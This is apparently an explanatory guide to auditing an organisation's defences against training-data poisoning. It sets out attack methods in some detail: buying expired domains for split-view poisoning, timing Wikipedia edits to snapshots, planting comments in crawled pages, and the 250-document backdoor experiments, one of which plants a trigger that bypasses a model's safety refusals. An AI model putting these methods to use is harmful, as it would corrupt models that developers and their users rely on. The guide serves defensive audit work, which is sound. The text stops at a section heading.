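# Auditing an organisation's defences against training-data poisoning

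## What data poisoning is and what an audit of defences examines

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or changing data that an AI model learns from, in order to change the model's behaviour. An attacker can do this by tampering with some of the records, documents or images in the training data, without access to the finished model. Organisations that train or adapt models use measures called controls to prevent, detect or limit poisoning, such as restricting who may edit a data set or filtering out suspicious records. In an audit, these controls are examined by people who don't run them, either from an outside firm or from a separate team in the same organisation.

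*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers misled a program that wrote detection signatures for computer worms. Attacks outside the laboratory are harder because the attacker needs some control over the training process, but a few are on record, including two against systems that kept learning from whatever the public sent them. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of putting it on Twitter in 2016, after users had poisoned it through their conversations. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to shift its spam filter in their favour.

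### How a model learns from data

A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, a program gives the model an example, measures the difference between its output and the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. It repeats this over the whole data set, often many times. For a classifier, which is a model that sorts inputs into categories, each example usually carries a label, such as "fraud" or "legitimate" for a payment. The training procedure doesn't check whether labels are true, so a false label affects the weights in the same way as a true one.

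Language models are trained in stages. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, the model practises predicting the next fragment of text. The correct answer is already in the text, so nobody has to label it, and developers can use whatever they can gather, mostly from the web. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion fragments, far more than any staff could read. The next stage, fine-tuning, is further training on a smaller data set for a particular use or behaviour. To make a chat assistant, for instance, developers typically fine-tune on example answers that people have written, then collect human judgements of which of two answers is better and train the model to produce the preferred kind.

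Different people can tamper with the data at each of these stages. Anyone who can publish a web page has some chance of getting text into pre-training data. Fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, as *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) points out. Many organisations only fine-tune a model that someone else pre-trained. Poisoned pre-training data can still affect them, since researchers have found hidden behaviours in pre-trained models that survive both fine-tuning and additional safety training.

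### What counts as poisoning

*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) covers 65 papers and found that some use "poisoning" only for the alteration of training data, while others include attackers who run the training themselves and hand over a corrupted model. The review calls the latter model poisoning, which also covers direct tampering with the weights, the training code or the stored model file. The distinction is worth keeping because the two need different defences. A perfect data filter does nothing against someone who edits the weights, and a cryptographic signature on the model file doesn't protect against poisoned data, because a model trained on such data is still an authentic file. A buyer of a finished model can rarely tell which kind of poisoning caused a fault.

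Poor data quality also differs from poisoning. Stale, unrepresentative or badly labelled records can distort a model just as much as planted ones, but a legal commentary that Mondaq published in July 2026 reserves "poisoning" for deliberate manipulation because the investigation, legal analysis and repair all differ. *Development-time threats*, part of a security guide from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), likewise leaves accidental falsehoods in web text outside the scope of security. Unlike someone who makes an honest mistake, an attacker can shape each record to pass a check, so standard quality checks, such as whether a value has the right format and lies in the allowed range, help only to some extent.

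In prompt injection, instructions in the input to a running language model alter its behaviour in ways the application's developer did not intend, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) explains. The model's weights do not change, and the behaviour normally stops when the offending text is removed. OWASP's 2026 list of the top ten risks for language-model applications ranks prompt injection first and data and model poisoning fifth, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

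Sources disagree on whether data poisoning includes tampering with documents that a model looks up while it answers. OWASP says it does, because those documents influence the model much as training data would. Vassilev and colleagues class it as indirect prompt injection. The narrower definition, in which poisoning changes what the model has learned, suits an audit of training better, though an auditor would still want to know who can edit the document store.

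### Sabotage, backdoors and clean labels

Sabotage poisoning makes a model worse on ordinary inputs. The crudest method is label flipping, in which the attacker supplies examples with wrong labels, and it may take a large share of the data to do much damage. In a subtler early attack on spam filters, researchers wrote spam emails containing long runs of words from legitimate mail. The filter learned to associate those words with spam and began to block genuine messages. Sabotage usually shows up in standard performance measures, because they cover the ordinary inputs it affects.

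A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The first demonstration, BadNets in 2017, targeted image classifiers. Its designers added a small patch to some training images and changed the labels of those images to a class they chose. The classifier learned to associate the patch with that class, and then assigned any image with the patch to it. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) lists single words, whole sentences and writing styles among the triggers researchers have used in text.

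Someone planting a backdoor wants the model to reliably do what they intend when the trigger is present and to behave as usual when it is not. The second aim makes backdoors hard to find. OWASP gives three reasons: a model contains no code that a reviewer could check for a backdoor, people can't interpret its parameters by looking at them, and testers typically use normal cases. The attacker must also get the trigger in front of the model once it is in use. This is easy with a payment system, since any customer can choose an amount.

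Some attacks have no trigger and still leave ordinary performance unchanged. The attacker picks a few inputs in advance, such as the payments of one merchant, and poisons the data so that the model gets only those wrong. Vassilev and colleagues treat this targeted poisoning as a separate category, while OWASP uses the same name for backdoors. An auditor will miss both kinds of attack if the test set doesn't contain the affected inputs.

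A clean-label attack is one in which every poisoned example carries a correct label. This limits how the attacker can poison the data, but the attack can still serve any of the aims above. Attackers face this limit when they can submit examples but someone else labels them, as with malware classifiers that learn from files the public uploads and take their labels from antivirus tools. For example, the sentence "I like Joe Biden" is correctly labelled as positive, but enough such sentences can teach a model to treat the name itself as a sign of approval. Clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned examples than attacks with false labels, but a reviewer who only checks whether the labels are right will miss them.

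### A fraud detector with a backdoor

Suppose a payments company trains a fraud detector on past transactions, and an attacker inserts fraudulent payments of exactly 413.77 labelled "legitimate" into the training data. The company tests the detector on 10,000 ordinary payments, half of them fraudulent. Later, an auditor who knows the trigger tests it on 1,000 fraudulent payments of 413.77.

| Payments in the test | Number | Approved | Blocked |
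|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate, no trigger | 5,000 | 4,900 | 100 |
| Fraudulent, no trigger | 5,000 | 100 | 4,900 |
| Fraudulent, with trigger | 1,000 | 950 | 50 |

On the normal test, the detector is right 98% of the time (9,800 out of 10,000), but it also approves 95% of the frauds that carry the trigger. This 95% is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. The count should include only frauds, because the detector would approve most legitimate payments anyway, and including them would inflate the rate. The rate also needs a baseline, which is the share of frauds approved without the trigger. Here, the trigger raises a fraud's chance of approval from 2% to 95%.

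The normal test would be unlikely to reveal this even if it happened to include a few of these frauds. If five of its 10,000 payments were frauds of 413.77 and the detector approved all five, the detector's score would fall by only 0.05 percentage points.

An attack on a model that writes text can succeed partially, so Fendley and colleagues define the attack success rate as an average. Each of the *n* triggered inputs gets a score *s* between 0 and 1 for how fully the output shows the planted behaviour (how insulting it is, for example), and the rate is (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ) / *n*. If every score is either 0 or 1, the rate is the share of triggered inputs that score 1, as in the fraud example.

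An auditor also needs to know the false positive rate of any check that looks for poison, which is the share of clean items it wrongly flags as poisoned. Suppose the company filters its training data. In a seeded test, the auditor takes a copy of 100,000 records presumed clean (a reference set), adds 500 poisoned ones, and runs the filter. If the filter flags 400 of the poisoned records and 2,000 of the clean ones, its false positive rate is 2,000 out of 100,000, or 2%.

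That sounds low, but of the 2,400 flagged records five in six are innocent. Someone has to look through them or throw them away, and discarding rare but valid records can make the model less accurate. Meanwhile 100 poisoned records have slipped through, and whether 100 are enough for a backdoor depends on how many an attack needs, which for language models seems to be a roughly fixed number rather than a share of the data. (The detector's own false alarms, the 100 legitimate payments that it blocked, are a separate matter.)

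### When to audit

An organisation can have its defences audited when it plans a system, when it designs the controls on training, and when it tests the system's security before release. Regulators' guidance follows a similar order. *Ensuring the security of an AI system’s development* (2026), from the French data protection authority CNIL, begins with a risk analysis, then covers checks on the sources and integrity of training data, and includes security audits in which testers attempt the most common attacks. CNIL's *Self-assessment guide for artificial intelligence (AI) systems* starts with questions to ask before using AI, then covers data collection and training.

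There is no model to test at the planning stage, so the auditor works from a list of intended data sources and asks who could alter each one. The main routes OWASP names are changing data in storage, in transit or at the supplier, and feeding in poisoned data through normal use of a live system, for instance by opening fake accounts to post favourable reviews. Insiders can use several of these routes. The auditor also examines provenance, the record of where data came from, who changed it and when. A source is easy to drop at this stage, but dropping it after training may mean retraining the model.

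The design of training controls covers pre-training, if the organisation does any, and the calibration stage. Here, calibration means all adjustment of a trained model before release: fine-tuning, training on human preferences, and setting decision thresholds, such as the fraud score above which the detector blocks a payment. Statisticians instead call a model well calibrated if its stated probabilities match outcomes, so that about 70% of the payments it rates 70% likely to be fraud turn out to be fraud. A detector can be well calibrated in this sense on ordinary payments and still have a backdoor.

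Much of the design audit concerns where each control sits in the training pipeline. One defence adds noise to training data to blur possible triggers, but OWASP warns that this has no effect on an attacker who can write to the data after that step. Filters have the same limitation. Filtering also has to happen before training, because it cannot remove what a model has already learned.

Security testing comes last, once there are controls and a finished model to attack. It includes both seeded tests and searches for triggers in the model.

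### What to ask of a control

At any of these points an auditor can check whether a control exists, whether it is carried out, and whether it works. The distinction comes from general security practice. NIST's glossary defines a *security control assessment* as testing how far controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome". SP 800-53A, NIST's methodology for assessors, has much the same three parts. NIST's first test, correct implementation, is stricter than checking that a control exists, but many questionnaires start with existence and some cover little else.

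CNIL's *Securing the processing* (2022), a self-assessment sheet, asks whether the organisation has taken measures against data poisoning, and which ones. An organisation could answer by listing its measures, without showing that they work. Another question is whether analysis of the logs would reveal an attempt at model poisoning. This does concern effectiveness, but an organisation could answer it in good faith without having tested it. In its 2026 guidance, CNIL recommends an action plan for verifying both that measures are in place and that the risk has fallen.

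A control can exist but be applied inconsistently or miss some of the poison. Suppose the payments company has a written rule that every weekly batch of new training records must pass through its filter. The rule and the software show that the control exists. The run logs for the year show that 46 of 52 batches were filtered and six went straight into training over the holidays, so staff carry out the control most of the time. The seeded test shows that the filter catches 400 of 500 poisoned records, at least for the kind of poison the auditor thought to make. If an attacker spread similar records evenly over the year, the company would catch about 71% of them rather than 80%, because six batches skipped the filter. An attacker who knew about the holiday gap could put all the records in those six batches, and the filter would catch none.

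## Mapping exposure at the planning stage: data gathered from the web

Most early research on poisoning assumed that an attacker could change part of the training data and studied the effects, so it gives an auditor little help in working out who could alter a web source. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) investigated how an outsider with little money could get altered data into a training set. They found two ways, and which one works depends on how the data set's maker distributes it.

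### Pages that change after indexing

Many large image data sets are published as an index, a list of web addresses with a caption or label for each, because storage costs, privacy and copyright discourage their makers from distributing the images themselves. Anyone who wants to train on the data downloads the images from those addresses, perhaps years later, and may receive something other than what the maker saw. Exploiting this difference is called split-view poisoning.

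An attacker's cheapest method is to buy expired domains. Website owners have to keep renewing their domain names, and when one lapses, anyone can register it and put new images at the old addresses. The attacker can't alter the captions in the index but can pick domains whose captions suit the attack.

In 2022, Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten data sets and calculated what share of the images an attacker could control by spending $1,000 on domains, starting with those that hosted the most images per dollar. The table shows five of the ten data sets. The shares are lower bounds, and the last column shows each share multiplied by the size of its data set.

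| Data set | Released | Images indexed | Share buyable for $1,000 | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 0.61% | 610 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 0.08% | 2,600 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.05% | 204,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 0.10% | 747,000 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.01% | 232,000 |

An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for $60 a year. Far fewer images can do damage, as researchers found when they replaced 1,000 images in a private copy of the dataset and trained an image model on it. In 60% of trials, the model gave a chosen picture the wrong label they wanted.

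Older data sets tend to contain more dead domains, but new ones are vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that an attacker could buy for under $1,000. People also still download old data sets. The researchers bought six domains from each of the ten data sets and logged requests for six months. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker who owned those domains could have poisoned. They looked for signs of such an attack on CC-3M and LAION-400M and found none.

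### What a hash check rejects

The proposed fix is for the maker of the data set to publish a cryptographic hash of each image, which is a short code calculated from the file's bytes. The user's download program recalculates the hash and discards any image whose hash differs from the published one. This stops split-view poisoning completely, as long as the images were clean when the maker hashed them.

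The hash depends on the image file's bytes, so resizing a photograph or saving it in a newer format changes the hash as much as substituting an unrelated picture would. Carlini and colleagues had a copy of CC-3M from 2018 and downloaded it again in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. A strict check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, or 62% of those available, although the researchers had found no attack on the data set. Perceptual hashes, which tolerate small changes to an image, would save most of these. But an attacker can craft a poisoned image that has the same perceptual hash as the original.

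Publishing hashes also doesn't guarantee that anyone is protected. FaceScrub and PubFig, another set of face images, came with hashes, yet of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them. LAION-5B, the collection that includes LAION-2B-en, came with hashes of the addresses and captions, which can't be used to check the images. Six data sets have added image hashes since the researchers contacted their makers, but three others released in 2023 had none. An organisation planning to use an index therefore needs to know whether it contains hashes of the content and whether its own download program checks them.

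### Edits timed to a snapshot

Wikipedia forbids automated copying of its live site, so model developers get its data from the snapshots of the whole encyclopedia that it releases regularly. Volunteers undo most vandalism within minutes, so a malicious edit made at a random time would rarely end up in a snapshot. In frontrunning poisoning, the attacker makes the edit just before the snapshot program reaches the article. A volunteer may undo the edit on the live site soon afterwards, but it stays in that snapshot permanently.

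The time at which a Wikipedia snapshot copies a given article is easy to predict. When Carlini and colleagues studied English Wikipedia, its snapshots began on the 1st and 20th of each month and took nearly a day. Several programs copied the articles in order of ID number at a steady pace, so each article came up at about the same point in every snapshot. The researchers could usually predict an article's time to within half an hour. From the error in these predictions and the time editors had taken to undo past edits, they estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of the English articles in a snapshot. Across 35 other languages, the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller Wikipedias often have more predictable snapshots, and data sets in those languages tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia.

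Nobody edited any articles to obtain these figures, and Wikipedia would probably block an account that tried to alter thousands of articles in a day. The estimate is more worrying if an attacker has a short list of targets, because they could try again at each snapshot.

One remedy is to snapshot the articles in random order. If editors need 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism and the snapshot takes 24 hours, this protects about 1 − 2.5/24 of the articles, or 90%. Another is to delay the snapshot's release and apply corrections from trusted moderators first. Lengthening the delay from five minutes to a day would raise the share of malicious edits that editors undo from 50% to 90%. Both remedies are weaker for articles that few people watch, and neither catches an edit that looks fine to a human reader.

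### Comment sections in crawled pages

Most pre-training text comes from neither an index of images nor Wikipedia but from general crawls of the web, above all the free archive Common Crawl. A crawl has no approved original to hash against and no moderators. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment that a stranger leaves under a web page would end up in training data. Three things have to happen. The page must carry comments, the comment must survive when a program strips the page down to plain text, and the page must then pass the developer's quality filters. They measured each step on a sample of 181,857 pages, using the openly published filters of the Dolma 3 data set:

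0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

About 0.13% of crawled pages could carry an attacker's comment into the training data, roughly twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3. To place 250 documents, the number that sufficed for a backdoor in one experiment, an attacker would have to comment on about 190,000 pages (250 / 0.0013). Graf and colleagues think an attacker could do this with automated posting. But they simulated the comments on saved pages, and spam protection on live sites might block many real ones.

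They then trained small language models on text that included comments praising one company over a rival, such as Citroen over Renault. The largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, favoured the attacker's company in 52.5% of test pairs when trained without the poison, and in 71.5% when poison made up 0.1% of the training text. Fine-tuning on clean examples of helpful answers removed most of the difference, leaving the poisoned model at 54.0% and the unpoisoned one at 51.3%. In the smallest model, about 40% of the effect remained. Fine-tuning seems to remove an opinion planted this way more easily than it removes some backdoors.

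An exposure map lists a web page's comment section separately from the page itself, because different people control the two. A developer can strip comments out, filter them separately, or compare two crawls of the same page and treat new comments as riskier. Online advertising didn't need its own entry, because the text of the adverts didn't appear in the plain text that ends up in training data.

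### What official guidance asks for

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom included much of this in their joint guidance, *AI Data Security* (2025). It names split-view and frontrunning poisoning, repeats the prices and percentages, and treats both attacks as viable threats to anyone who uses web-scale data. It follows NIST's six lifecycle stages. The measures relevant to poisoning are divided among those stages roughly as follows.

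| Stage | What the agencies recommend |
|---|---|
| Plan and design | Work out the threats and design the data's protection before collecting any |
| Collect and process data | Inspect data before taking it in, compare hashes at download, sign the data set on arrival, record where it came from |
| Build and use the model | Check the database's certificate before each training run and stop if it fails; filter the data before every process that changes the model's parameters |
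| Verify and validate | Test the model again whenever new data or user feedback goes into it |
| Deploy and use | Restrict access and watch for unusual behaviour |
| Operate and monitor | Repeat the risk assessment and the security audits |

The provenance record should be an append-only ledger, a database that lets people add entries but not change old ones. Whoever changes the data should add a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but others can verify. A hash shows that a file has changed, and a signature also shows who approved the new version. When staff crop an image or correct a record, they add the result as a new entry with a note of the change. This solves the problem of harmless changes failing a hash check, at least for changes made inside the organisation.

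The agencies suggest that buyers of outside data and models require a formal certificate in which the supplier attests that its systems are free from *known* compromised data. A supplier that has never looked for poisoned data could honestly sign this. The agencies also want developers of base models to provide evidence that their filters work, such as test results, which would give a buyer more information. They concede that filtering at web scale is still done on a best-effort basis, and they advise organisations that can't check crawled data properly not to use it for now.

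The speed of a change may not reliably distinguish poisoning from data drift, the ordinary change in inputs over time. The NSA and its partners suggest that gradual change more likely means drift and abrupt change more likely means an attack. That may hold for crude sabotage, but poisoning added a few records a week would look like drift, and a backdoor needn't change ordinary performance at all.

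The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) goes further on bought components in its supply-chain guidance, which it updated in March 2026 and issued with agencies from seven other countries. It recommends an AI bill of materials, an inventory of a system's parts that includes the sources of its training data. Outside data should first be tested on an isolated system, approved model versions should be kept in a register, and contracts can give the buyer audit rights. The Centre notes that hashes and signatures only verify data against its source, so they miss anything that went wrong before publication. It also warns that comparing data with historical data is useless if the historical data is poisoned too. The same applies to every reference set an auditor uses.

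### The Pravda network

The best-documented attempt to influence AI systems through web text is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Russian material in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimates that the network published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. The sites have very few human readers, and one of the English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month. The project concluded that the material was intended for machines and called the tactic "LLM grooming" (LLM stands for large language model). It inferred that intent from the volume of articles and the lack of human readers. *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, an article by the project's researchers in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, calls the intent only "potential".

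Studies disagree on whether the network has influenced chatbots. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots with 15 false claims from the network for *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). Its analysts presented each claim as a neutral question, as a question that assumed it was true, and as a request meant to produce misinformation. A third of the answers repeated the claim. A few weeks later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, gave four chatbots 13 prompts, several times each, from locations in Britain and Switzerland. They found that only 5% of answers supported the false claim.

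They blamed data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. Of the 34 citations of the network, 14 came from NewsGuard's very specific prompts and the other 20 from prompts about details that only Pravda sites had covered, such as particular claims about biological laboratories. If flooding the web had worked, they argued, the citations should have turned up in answers to all sorts of questions.

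For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (late 2026), the Global Disinformation Index chose topics because Kremlin-aligned sites covered them and mainstream media didn't. For *LLM grooming, measured* (late 2026), a study for a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies collected AI assistants' answers to questions about Latvia's parliamentary election and looked at which sources the assistants cited.

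| Study | Systems | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 10 chatbots | 450 | 34% repeated the false claim; 12% linked to the network |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 4 chatbots | 416 | 5% supported the false claim; 8% cited the network |
| GDI | Claude Sonnet 5, Mistral Large | 128 each | 70% and 71% repeated a contested or false claim |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | 4 assistants | 18,263 | 34.6% of Russian-language answers cited hostile-state sources, against 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian |

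Much of the spread comes from which questions were asked and what counted as repeating a claim. NewsGuard counted an answer as repeating a claim even if it also urged caution, as long as it did no more than that. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard's scoring, its use of prompts designed to get around safety measures, and its failure to publish all its prompts. GDI also counted answers that repeated a claim and then questioned it. Mistral presented the claim as true in 48% of the answers that repeated it and Claude in 28%, or about 34% and 20% of all their answers. These rates are still high, which is expected because the questions were chosen to be hard.

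Flooding and data voids also overlap. Someone who publishes thousands of articles a day will fill voids, and can create one by inventing an event that no newspaper has reason to cover. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that some voids may be artificial. But voids don't explain everything. In the Latvian study, hostile-state sources appeared most often on well-documented topics, and nearly all were openly Russian outlets and institutions. The Pravda network accounted for 44 of 4,531 such citations, according to Defence24's *Russia did not need to take over artificial intelligence*. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to how the assistants select sources in each language.

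### Learned in training or looked up

None of these studies shows that the Pravda network changed what a model had learned. The chatbots could search the web, and a link in an answer suggests that the chatbot retrieved the page. In one of NewsGuard's examples, a chatbot cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025, weeks before the audit came out in March. A model already in service would almost certainly have had to find that article through a search.

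There is separate evidence for the training route, though it concerns state media in general. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports six studies that together indicate that government control of the media affects models' answers through their training data. The studies include a search of open training data for state-coordinated text, pre-training experiments, and tests of commercial models. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), researchers matched a database of state-controlled outlets against FineWeb, a large collection of crawled text, and found that state media made up as much as 17.8% of the data in Uyghur. Most state media presumably writes for people, so this is not poisoning in the strict sense, but it suggests how large a share of the data a determined publisher could supply in a language with little text online.

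An auditor can separate the two routes by asking the same questions with web search on and off. A false claim that persists without search comes from the model itself, although the test can't show which training documents it came from. Looking for links in the answers is less reliable, because GDI found that Claude sometimes searched without citing any sources.

An operator can block a website from search results within a day, but removing text that a model has learned from may require retraining. The developers of one multilingual model therefore excluded the Pravda network's sites before training, as *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports. Blocking is incomplete because the network keeps adding domains and its material also appears elsewhere. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* documents Wikipedia contributors steadily citing the network as a source. When GDI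 gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, the number of answers that drew on those sites in search fell from 30 of 34 to 1, but about as many answers as before agreed with the false claim.

### An exposure map for a hospital

Suppose a hospital wants a language model to draft replies to patients' messages. It plans to buy a base model and fine-tune it on 40,000 question-and-answer pairs from a data company, together with the text of 3,000 public web pages about medicines and illnesses. After launch, 600 clinicians will correct the drafts, and the hospital will train the model further on their corrections each month.

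| Source | Who can change it | When | How a change would be noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | The developer's staff; anyone whose text got into the pre-training data, including commenters; whoever hosts the file | Until the developer's last training run, or until download for the file itself; again with each new version | A hash reveals a swapped file. Poisoned training data leaves no such mark, so the hospital relies on the developer's evidence and its own tests |
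| Purchased data set | The company's staff and contractors; the people it collected from; hospital staff with write access | Before the company signs the data, and between delivery and each training run | The signature reveals changes after signing. For earlier ones, clinicians read a sample while the data is in quarantine |
| Scraped text | Site owners, wiki editors, commenters, buyers of lapsed domains | Until the hospital saves its copy | Staff compare the page with an earlier copy, check who owns the domain, and look for the same advice elsewhere |
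| Staff feedback | Any of the 600 clinicians, anyone with a stolen login, database administrators | Continuously, including after release | Logs tie each correction to an account, and a second clinician reviews a sample |

The scraped text is the easiest data to secure. LAION's makers couldn't distribute billions of images, but a hospital can store 3,000 pages on a laptop, copyright permitting. If it kept only addresses and hashes and downloaded the pages again before training, even a new date in the footer would make a page fail the hash check. If it saves the pages when its pharmacists review them, it can train on exactly what they read. Review matters most for rare diseases and little-used drugs, where one planted page may be most of the text available on the web.

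The hospital should find out whether the data it is buying is text or a list of links. A list of links would bring back the split-view problem, even though the data comes from a supplier.

Feedback is the source the plan is most likely to miss, since staff may not think of corrections as training data. The NSA and its partners want organisations to secure it to the same standard. A stolen account that entered one false correction each working day would add about 250 in a year, without a sudden jump that a monitoring system could catch. The hospital would have a better chance of catching them if it counted corrections by account and by drug, and if a second clinician had to approve any correction about doses before it entered training.

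That leaves the base model, the part that the most people could have influenced and that the hospital is least able to inspect. The hospital has the most leverage before it signs the contract, when it can ask for a list of training data sources, test results for the developer's filters, prompt notice of incidents and the right to audit. If the developer refuses, switching to another model at this point would take some weeks of procurement. After fine-tuning, the hospital would have to train and test the replacement from the beginning.

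## Deciding how much data to check: the 250-document experiment

Once an organisation knows which sources an outsider could alter, it has to decide how much of each to check. That depends on how many poisoned items an attack needs. Research on pre-training had usually assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. Because larger models are trained on more data, this would make attacks harder as models grow. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, published in October 2025, tested that assumption. Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities found that an attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the data.

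### Seventy-two poisoned models

The researchers trained language models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They gave each model about 20 tokens (fragments of text) per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of data. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

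Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The aim was a model that writes gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. To measure this, the researchers gave each model 300 test passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of what it wrote. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is, token by token. If the *m* tokens of an output had probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₘ, then

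perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₘ) / *m*)

Picking at random from 50 equally likely tokens gives a perplexity of 50. The researchers judged that text had visibly broken down once the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

At every model size, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The table compares the 250 documents, which averaged 1,680 tokens each, with the number an attacker would need under the 0.1% assumption.

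| Model | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

The 250 documents had the weakest effect on the smallest model, although they made up a larger share of its training data than of any other model's. If the share had mattered, the effect should have been far stronger on that model than on the largest. The backdoor also appeared after a model had trained on roughly the same number of poisoned documents, between 100 and 250, however much clean text came between them.

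"Near-constant" is a fair description of the number of poisoned documents needed, but the experiment tested only three amounts. The number needed could have varied between 100 and 250 without changing which runs succeeded. Model size and data also grew together in the main comparison, and larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, which may partly offset the dilution of the poison in more data. The runs with half and double the data separate the two factors, but only for the smaller models and over a fourfold range of data.

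A set of experiments that needed less compute supports the same conclusion for a different behaviour. The researchers took a half-trained 6.9-billion-parameter model and continued its training with poison that made it switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and runs had similar attack success rates after training on the same number of poisoned examples. Putting many poisoned examples in the same training step made each one less effective, perhaps because learning the behaviour takes a certain number of separate adjustments to the model.

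### Fewer examples in fine-tuning

For fine-tuning, Souly and colleagues used a backdoor that could do real harm. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase followed them. Increasing the ordinary training data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success. They fitted a formula to these runs, in which *b* is the number of poisoned examples and *n* the size of the whole data set:

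attack success rate ≈ 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^*b*)

By this formula, an attacker who wants 80% success needs about 30 poisoned examples in a data set of 1,000 and about 34 in one of 100,000. The researchers caution that other formulas could fit about as well, so the finding that the number needed depends only weakly on *n* is more trustworthy than the exact numbers.

The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service to answer in German after a trigger. The attack's success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the data set held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The training settings mattered more than the amount of clean data. With 1,000 examples, raising the learning rate (how far each step adjusts the weights) sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20. The attack mostly failed when all the poisoned examples came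 at the beginning of fine-tuning, because the clean examples that followed gradually removed the backdoor.

### Gibberish, small models and later training

Making a model write gibberish is disruptive but does limited harm. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the result doesn't show that 250 documents could make a leading model leak data, and that the largest model tested was much smaller than leading ones. Anthropic concedes both points in its own account of the work, saying that nobody knows whether the pattern holds for larger models and that earlier research had already found it harder to plant insecure code or a way around safety training.

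Later training may also weaken a backdoor. When the researchers trained the poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo on at least 100 examples of German questions with English answers, the attack success rate fell below 30%. Similar training brought the 6.9-billion-parameter model's rate almost to zero. But these examples countered exactly the behaviour the researchers had planted, and a developer who doesn't know what an attacker planted can't choose examples so precisely.

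Gibberish poison may not reach the model if the developer has a language model rewrite web text before training. Graf and colleagues found that this rewriting removed the poison from gibberish-type documents but left about two-thirds of planted factual claims intact, so it gives much less protection against poison that reads like normal prose.

Publishing the result could encourage attackers, but Anthropic argues that it helps defenders more, because the attacker has to choose the poison first and the defender can inspect the data and the model afterwards. It also argues that attackers could always produce enough documents but have difficulty getting any text into a training set, and that someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer. The experiment didn't test whether a longer page would work, but if it would, an auditor can't assume that the poison is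 spread over 250 separate pages.

### What follow-up work found in 2026

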